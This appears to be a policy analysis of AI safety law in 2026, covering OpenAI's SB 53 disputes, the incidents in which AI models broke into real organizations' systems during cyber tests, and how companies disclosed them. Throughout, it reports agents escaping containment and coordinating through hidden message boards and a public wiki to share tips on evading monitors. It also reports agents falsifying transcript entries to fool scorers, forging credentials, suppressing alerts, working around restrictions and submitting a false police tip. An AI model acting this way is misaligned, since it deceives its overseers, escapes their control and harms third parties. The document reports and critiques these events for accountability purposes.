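### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but chose the higher rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

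OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for two kinds of safeguard on the behaviour of a model rated High for cybersecurity. Misuse safeguards stop malicious users. OpenAI had many of these, including a conversation monitor that testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat. Misalignment safeguards contain a model that works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI lacked these.

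Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company explained that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months. But the monitoring was not in real time, and OpenAI conceded that it did not protect against harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report.

OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that combined a High cyber rating with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Gallagher points out that the card's introduction said OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, while the caveat came on page 29.

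Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

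### Two readings of one clause

The disputed clause is in a table that describes the risks of each capability level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" whenever OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. This item doesn't mention autonomy, but the risk column refers to models that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The dispute is about whether those words also limit the safeguard or only describe the risk.

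OpenAI has a reasonable argument. Elsewhere in the framework, it promises safeguards that sufficiently minimize "the associated risk". If the risk arises only with an autonomous model, there is nothing to minimize when the model lacks autonomy.

The ambiguity OpenAI cited in February was already there when the framework came out in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from that month, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cyber rating but added "probably", because long-range autonomy might be the real trigger. The review also called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so it is unlikely to have been written to help the company.

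The Midas Project's reading still fits the text better. When OpenAI wanted a condition on a safeguard, it usually wrote one into the list. For example, misuse safeguards apply only to external deployment. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already proposes a misalignment report for any autonomous model with a High rating in any category, so the item in the cyber list would add little on OpenAI's reading.

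Under the framework, OpenAI can also cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that its protection against a misaligned model is adequate. This suggests that the requirement applies to models without autonomy too, and that OpenAI must argue that a model lacks it. OpenAI told Fortune that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy, so the company may already have done some of this work without treating it as a requirement.

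### An ability that nobody could measure

Even on OpenAI's reading, it needed the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests and no settled threshold for this ability. It relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

Other evidence in the system card was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, the model succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. The company wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, gave it.

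The model was also good at sabotage when testers asked for it. Apollo Research scored it 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, although the model rarely deceived anyone without being asked. These were short tasks in a simple simulation, so they don't show that it could sabotage real research without getting caught.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it was. But it assumed that the model had too little autonomy to matter, even though it could not properly measure that autonomy. Its caution about cybersecurity makes its assumption about autonomy hard to defend, especially as the two abilities overlap. A model can earn a High cyber rating by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, which is close to OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy.

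OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Adding one sentence to the framework would have made the release easier to defend without making the model safer. It would also have raised questions about why OpenAI was narrowing a safeguard just before releasing a model that might need it.

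The case may discourage companies from being candid, because OpenAI published the limits of its monitoring and its critics used them against it. The Midas Project would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had written a vaguer card. In the concealment model, legal trouble that follows an honest admission adds to D, the cost of disclosure. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating a company that volunteers a lapse more leniently than one that hides it.

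The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's experimental models had broken into another company's systems. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards. The break-in was the kind of failure they were supposed to prevent, but it involved different models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed them in February.

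### The missing risk tiers

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document for meeting its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI names it as its official framework under SB 53 and also uses it to summarize its compliance with the EU's code of practice. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It uses three tiers to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are.

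Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's second accusation on September 14. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. None of the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September gave a risk tier in any category. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

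In its new framework, OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. It did not expressly promise to publish the tiers, and it did not define any for harmful manipulation. Fortune described the framework as a firmer commitment to give each model a tier in all four categories.

| Category | Tiers in the new framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
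|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only partial, through AI self-improvement |

Leaving out Astra's Tier 3 label for cyberattacks hid almost nothing, because a reader with both documents can work out the tier from OpenAI's rating of Critical for cybersecurity.

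Readers cannot do the same for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" in several kinds of evaluation, including when developers monitor its written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded that monitoring when testers told it to. Without a published tier, outsiders don't know whether OpenAI considers this reliable enough for Tier 2.

The Midas Project could make a stronger argument that does not depend on tiers. In the new framework, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it probably broke its framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to summarize the result when it released the model. OpenAI could answer that its system card covered the subject under other headings, for example by reporting tests in which Astra evaded monitoring. But readers cannot learn from test results alone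 how likely OpenAI thinks severe harm is.

OpenAI's point about the Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter either, because the company chose the newer framework for SB 53, though the older one may well guide its daily work. The Midas Project also noted that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so assessing a model against it cannot fill the gap. OpenAI has not published a later explanation that resolves this, and there is no public ruling on either accusation.

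### Why companies write weaker rules for the law

Anthropic wrote a thin compliance document for SB 53 and kept its detailed promises in a voluntary policy. OpenAI followed the same pattern with its second framework. Comparing OpenAI's two documents shows what the company was willing to put in the legal one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
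| Most dangerous cyber capabilities | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |
| Outside evaluation of a model | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it decides that deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Loss of control | No category of its own | One of four categories |

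The legal document is weaker on halting development and outside evaluation but broader on loss of control, which is also one of the four risks named in the EU's code. Legislators can therefore make a company address a subject, but if they let the company set the standard, it can choose one that is hard to violate.

xAI's old limit on lying shows why precision is risky for a company. Anyone could see that the company's coding model exceeded the limit, but that was in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Under the law, the same precise promise could have led to a fine, while a company that had promised only to "consider" its models' honesty would have been safe.

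The fines alone are probably too small to explain such caution. Suppose a company releases six models a year, makes ten precise promises about each, and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one. It would break three promises a year on average and face at most $3 million in fines, which is 0.015% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The company has more to fear from headlines about breaking the law, and from lawyers who could use a broken promise against it in a larger case.

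Gallagher argues that if companies write their own rules, those rules will converge on the weakest ones, and that auditing does not solve this because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin compliance document. An independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes accounting standards for American companies, and Gallagher wants something similar for AI.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed an alternative in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Nobody has built such a system for frontier AI.

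As a simpler first step, California could require companies to state each commitment precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether they kept it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to define long-range autonomy and name a test for it, or admit that it had none. Companies could still set easy targets, but everyone could see how easy they were.

The law has already made watchdogs more effective in one respect. By comparing the same kinds of public documents as before, the Midas Project can now accuse a company of breaking the law, not just its promises, which gives the company more reason to respond. The American Enterprise Institute counts holding developers to their safety commitments among the advantages of mandatory transparency. So far the law has done this only partly. OpenAI explained and defended its conduct both times it was accused and promised to clarify the disputed wording,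 but it announced no new safeguards or risk tiers.

### What California still lacks

In the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi called the law a "critical first step". According to Ziosi, California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing companies' claims. It also has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

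Independent assessment would have helped most in the two OpenAI disputes, because assessors can check things that outsiders can't check from the system cards alone. An assessor with access to GPT-5.3-Codex could have tested the model's autonomy before the release, or at least reported that no good test existed. An assessor with access to internal records could also find out whether OpenAI estimated Astra's loss-of-control risk.

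An assessor cannot decide what an ambiguous legal promise means. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model. A state office could do this by publishing guidance or answering a company's questions in advance. It would need enough expertise to judge the company's interpretation for itself.

Better incident information would help the state check claims about how a model behaves inside a company. OpenAI cited its internal monitoring as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, but the public has only the company's summary. If the monitoring had caught the model bypassing a control, OpenAI would not necessarily have had to report it, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A broader reporting duty would produce more reports, including many trivial ones. Ziosi therefore lists how to sort incident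 information among the choices California has to make early.

### No known request for a fine

Only the attorney general's office can seek fines under SB 53. In February the office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said that the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

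The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the summer's break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks penalties, but its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be used in the case. There is no public sign that the state has sought a fine under SB 53 from OpenAI or any other developer.

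## How four companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, July to October 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. As far as anyone has reported, no American law required them to tell the public, so their choices are the closest thing to an experiment in voluntary disclosure.

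OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment inside the company and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The other three companies had hired the same contractor, Irregular, to run hacking exercises against invented targets. Irregular's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and the models attacked real companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
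|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April | Break-in at one company | Break-ins at three companies in May |
| When the company knew | Warning signs from late May, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 24 | By August 5, probably late July | Late July |
| Notice to victims | July 20, after Hugging Face had caught the attack | July 27, with one victim still out of reach on July 30 | No date given | Google contacted them but gave no date |
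| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 5 | September 18 |
| Trigger | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alert | OpenAI's disclosure | A report in The Information | A report in The Wall Street Journal |
| Detail given | A short statement, then a 37-page report five weeks later | A long account of each incident | A few sentences and a promise of more | A few sentences |

### One day or eight weeks

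Hugging Face was the first to disclose a break-in, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was or which model it used.

OpenAI did not know either. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led its staff to strange activity in their own research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

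OpenAI told the public about the break-in on July 21, one day after it understood what had happened. It could hardly have kept the incident secret for long, because the victim had gone to the police and had the server's name. In the concealment model, the chance of exposure, q, was close to 1.

The technical report also describes earlier, less flattering events. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 11 the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

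Counting from late May, OpenAI took eight weeks to tell the public that its agents were getting onto the internet, about as long as Google kept quiet about Gemini. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. Yet responders had found it eight days earlier. This looks more like poor internal communication than a cover-up, since a company trying to hide the warnings would probably not have published the dates its staff received them.

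### An account in instalments

OpenAI (2026) announced in the title of its July 21 statement that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address" a security incident. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI did not say what data the models had reached or how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems.

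One sentence in OpenAI's statement gave the company more credit than it had earned. Right after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the attack. By OpenAI's later account, the team had discovered agents misbehaving in the company's own systems and at first saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next paragraph of the statement did credit Hugging Face with detecting the attack on its side, and OpenAI may have written the statement in haste.

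Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, asked the company for a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The bullet points included new information, such as the models' use of four accounts on four other services.

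At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, OpenAI's staff traced the message board back to May and described the agents' attacks on the company's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, had to reconstruct the dates from a video of the talk. The full technical report followed on August 26.

The facts that reflected worst on OpenAI's management came out last. The August 26 documents were the first to disclose that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI did have a lot to piece together, since the agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face alone, and an incomplete early statement is better than silence.

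### A review with dates set by OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an outside review the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that, apart from cuts they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

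The findings reflected badly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

However, OpenAI defined the period under review, and the reviewers looked mostly at July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) lists other subjects that the agreement excluded, such as how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI investigated. The reviewers could therefore establish what the agents did that week, but not what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand, which matters more for judging the company's honesty.

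*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. His criticism is fair about the incident as a whole, but it seems too harsh on the part the reviewers examined, where they had good evidence and reached embarrassing conclusions.

### The German wiki

OpenAI was much less open about a related incident. For roughly two months, its agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as another message board. The Nightingale researchers counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June. Anyone could read the site, so outsiders could find the evidence without a leak.

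OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, a denial that, as Nolan describes it, is narrower than the employees' claim. The company did not disclose when it learned about the wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

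The wiki affair makes OpenAI's July disclosure weaker evidence that the company is generally candid. The victim in the July case already held part of the evidence, whereas OpenAI faced only volunteer moderators over the wiki and stayed silent. California's lawsuit in November alleged 80 or more incidents, so there may be many others that the company never announced.

### Three companies with the same faulty test

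Anthropic began looking for break-ins before anyone had accused it of one. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had found three incidents by July 24. It told Irregular and began contacting the victims on July 27. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed anything, so Anthropic could plausibly have kept the incidents secret longer than OpenAI could.

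Anthropic's account, published on July 30, included many details that reflected badly on it. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model identified the company as real and continued the attack. Anthropic also admitted that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Anthropic was gentler about the cause, at first judging the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in how the models were inclined to behave. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also covered a fourth break-in, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.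 The public could follow this change of mind because Anthropic had published the facts along with its first interpretation.

Meta gave far less detail. On August 5 it confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The most specific details came from people who told The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta told Fortune that it would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

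Google waited the longest of the four companies to disclose, confirming the break-ins on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

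### Google's reason for staying silent

Google thought it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Adkins said that "the model acted appropriately", because it stopped each time it detected that it was in the wrong company's systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the victims. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reports, says that Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and did not count it as misalignment.

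If Google's account is right, its incidents did less damage than Anthropic's worst case, and a company that announced every harmless error would make the serious ones harder to notice. But Gemini had still entered three real companies' systems without permission, and the public has an interest in whether Google and its contractor could contain the model, as well as in the model's intent. Anthropic disclosed even the case in which one of its three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

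Google had kept quiet about an incident because it was not misalignment. OpenAI gave almost the opposite reason for its silence about the wiki incident, saying that it was misalignment but similar to cases it had already disclosed. Each company was applying a test it had chosen for itself. OpenAI also said that the industry had no standard for reporting such events, which was a fair point, and it promised to publish a reporting framework of its own.

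Google's silence is also hard to explain with the concealment model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by early August, so a disclosure by Google would have attracted less attention, and D, the loss from disclosing, was probably small. Irregular and the victims knew what had happened, and journalists were looking for similar cases, so q, the risk of exposure, was high. A company making this calculation should have disclosed. Google may have underestimated q, or it may have sincerely thought there was nothing to report.

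### How one disclosure led to another

The disclosures were linked. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had come forward. It then told Irregular about the faulty test, which is probably how Meta and Google learned of their own incidents within days. Journalists found out about both incidents. Hugging Face's decision to go public helped start this series of disclosures, though OpenAI's alert on July 19 might have led the company to Hugging Face anyway.

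Pressure from journalists and competitors therefore worked quickly, but it depended on someone admitting an attack first. If OpenAI had covered up the attack, Anthropic might never have looked, and Google might never have learned that Gemini had broken into three companies.

The Irregular cases are the closest to a fair comparison, because they involved the same contractor and the same fault, and none of the companies had a legal duty to disclose. But Anthropic had found its incidents itself and could prepare an account, whereas journalists reached Meta so soon that nobody can tell whether it would have come forward or waited as long as Google. Google reportedly had the least harm to disclose. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have made it more damaging to keep a secret that came out later. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of a habit of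 candour from the effect of these circumstances.

### Was a report due under SB 53?

SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident to the state. The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of the break-ins, so it is the best test of that definition.

| Event that SB 53 covers | Facts of the Hugging Face attack | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, their alteration or theft, leading to death or injury | Nobody died or suffered an injury | No |
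| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Known harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody suffered an injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, showing materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Agents got round controls and falsified some records | Arguable |

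The first of the deception clause's three conditions is that the model deceived its developer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. But these entries were meant to fool the automated scorer that the agents thought would read the transcripts, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The entries were also small trials that were easy to notice. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different from deceiving the company that set it. A critic could answer that a developer's automated checks are part of its monitoring, and that agents also forged administrator credentials to get past its controls.

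The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception would not help OpenAI much, because this test measured whether models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The company could reply that a model told to hack will naturally try tricks.

Under SB 53, it also matters whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, which makes it awkward to claim that the risk was unchanged, but SB 53 doesn't specify how large the increase must be. The deception itself must also show the higher risk, and most of the danger here came from the agents' hacking skills and teamwork.

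A lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI owed California a report, but the opposite argument is probably stronger. Pho reported that the law did not cover the attack, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that no American transparency law would cover such events. Because incident reports are confidential, the public might not know if OpenAI had filed one as a precaution.

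In this case the law would not have made OpenAI disclose sooner. Its 15-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A rule requiring developers to report any unintended internet access by a model under test might have led to an earlier report. Under that rule, the late-May sighting would have been reported by about June 10, a month before the attack, if the team that saw it had recognized it as reportable. The team might not have, since even on June 27 on-call staff saw no need to stop a test.

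Google's case falls even further outside SB 53, because nobody has suggested that Gemini deceived Google. If the law had covered every break-in and required a public notice within 15 days, Google would have had to disclose the incident by mid-August, about five weeks before it did. With a confidential report on the same date, officials would have known, but the public would still not have known until The Wall Street Journal reported the incident.

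OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki under the EU's wider definition. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received the report, but would not say when. Europeans learned about the wiki from the news. If the report came before Reuters published its story, a legal duty made OpenAI tell a regulator what it was keeping from the public and from members of Congress. If it came afterwards, the journalists deserve the credit.

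### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic reported another set of incidents on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

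In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so the tip probably didn't harm an investigation. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026).

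The complaint covers both how long Anthropic took to notice the tip and how long it took to tell the police. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because it usually starts when the company discovers the incident. The case also shows that a public report is not enough, because people whose systems a model has interfered with need to be told directly and soon, while there is still time to check for damage. In July, Anthropic had started contacting victims within three days of finding the break-ins.

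SB 53 would not have required a report about the Philadelphia incident either, since a false tip to the police does not deceive the developer and nobody was injured. Anthropic disclosed the October incidents anyway, which counts in favour of self-disclosure, although it got critical headlines for it.

### Break-ins that the companies had missed

OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and Google heard about the May break-ins in late July. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), security researcher Charlie Eriksen praised Anthropic for disclosing its findings quickly but worried that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long such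 behaviour had gone undetected at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies did not know about these break-ins, so no penalty for concealment could have made them disclose sooner. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a duty to search old test records after a rival reports an incident. Anthropic's search took about two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring.

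## Investigations, lawsuits and calls for stronger law, August to December 2026

On August 21, 2026, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, which it had opposed in 2025. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protection throughout a model's development. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for federal regulation.

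### A change of mind or an attempt to shape the rule

The attack may have changed OpenAI's mind. It involved the company's own models and showed that a serious incident could fall outside SB 53. The amendment would also have given OpenAI a new duty just as it faced questions about its testing.

But OpenAI may also have expected a stricter law and wanted to choose the definitions. Its proposal covered only behaviour that could both get a model past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. Some of the year's incidents would not have met both conditions.

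| Event in 2026 | Would OpenAI's wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Claude reached several hundred rows of a real company's data | Yes |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems but reportedly took nothing | Arguable, because it could have taken something |
| OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's own services | No, because there was no third party |
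| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | Probably not, because anyone could read the site |
| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | No, because it exposed nothing confidential |

The attack on OpenAI's own service is the most serious omission. Staff discovered it on July 5, six days before the agents reached Hugging Face, so an early report might have helped. OpenAI asked for better protection against models that get round a company's internal controls, but a duty to protect its systems wouldn't oblige it to report a failure.

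Judging by what employees later told Reuters, some people at OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when the company proposed a definition that left it out. The policy team may not have meant to exclude it, since they may have been describing the one incident everybody was talking about.

The request was also cheap to make. California's legislative session ended on August 31, which left legislators ten days to act on it.

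OpenAI could sincerely want a stronger law and still prefer one that covers little beyond its best-known failure. Altman's call for federal regulation is just as hard to interpret, since a federal law could add protection or replace stricter state rules. OpenAI's support for a rule that covered the July 5 incident would be better evidence that it had changed its mind.

### California sues under older laws

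In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information and told a conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

The lawsuit rests on two general laws much older than the AI industry. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it threatens any computer connected to the internet.

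These laws suit the case better than SB 53, because the attack probably wasn't a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines one. They also let the attorney general seek more than fines, which are all he can seek under SB 53. In this lawsuit he is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates and for any profits from the alleged violations.

The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total will depend mainly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of 100,000 customers who received a misleading assurance (a hypothetical number), the total would be $500 million.

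### The assurances about testing

The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to stop them from escaping. It says OpenAI deliberately removed or left out the safeguards it gives public models, and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

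Removing safeguards for a test is not dishonest, since a developer can hardly measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. The claim of deception depends on whether OpenAI's assurances about containment and monitoring were true, and on what it knew when it gave them. The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether staff ignored warnings while the company kept reassuring the public, which would have been dishonest, or missed them, which may have been only careless.

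Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited two. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A prosecutor could hardly ignore such admissions, but using them in court makes candour riskier for every developer, as the Midas Project's use of OpenAI's system card did in February.

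### More than 80 losses of control

The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) treats all of them as undisclosed, but by the state's count, a little over 50 were.

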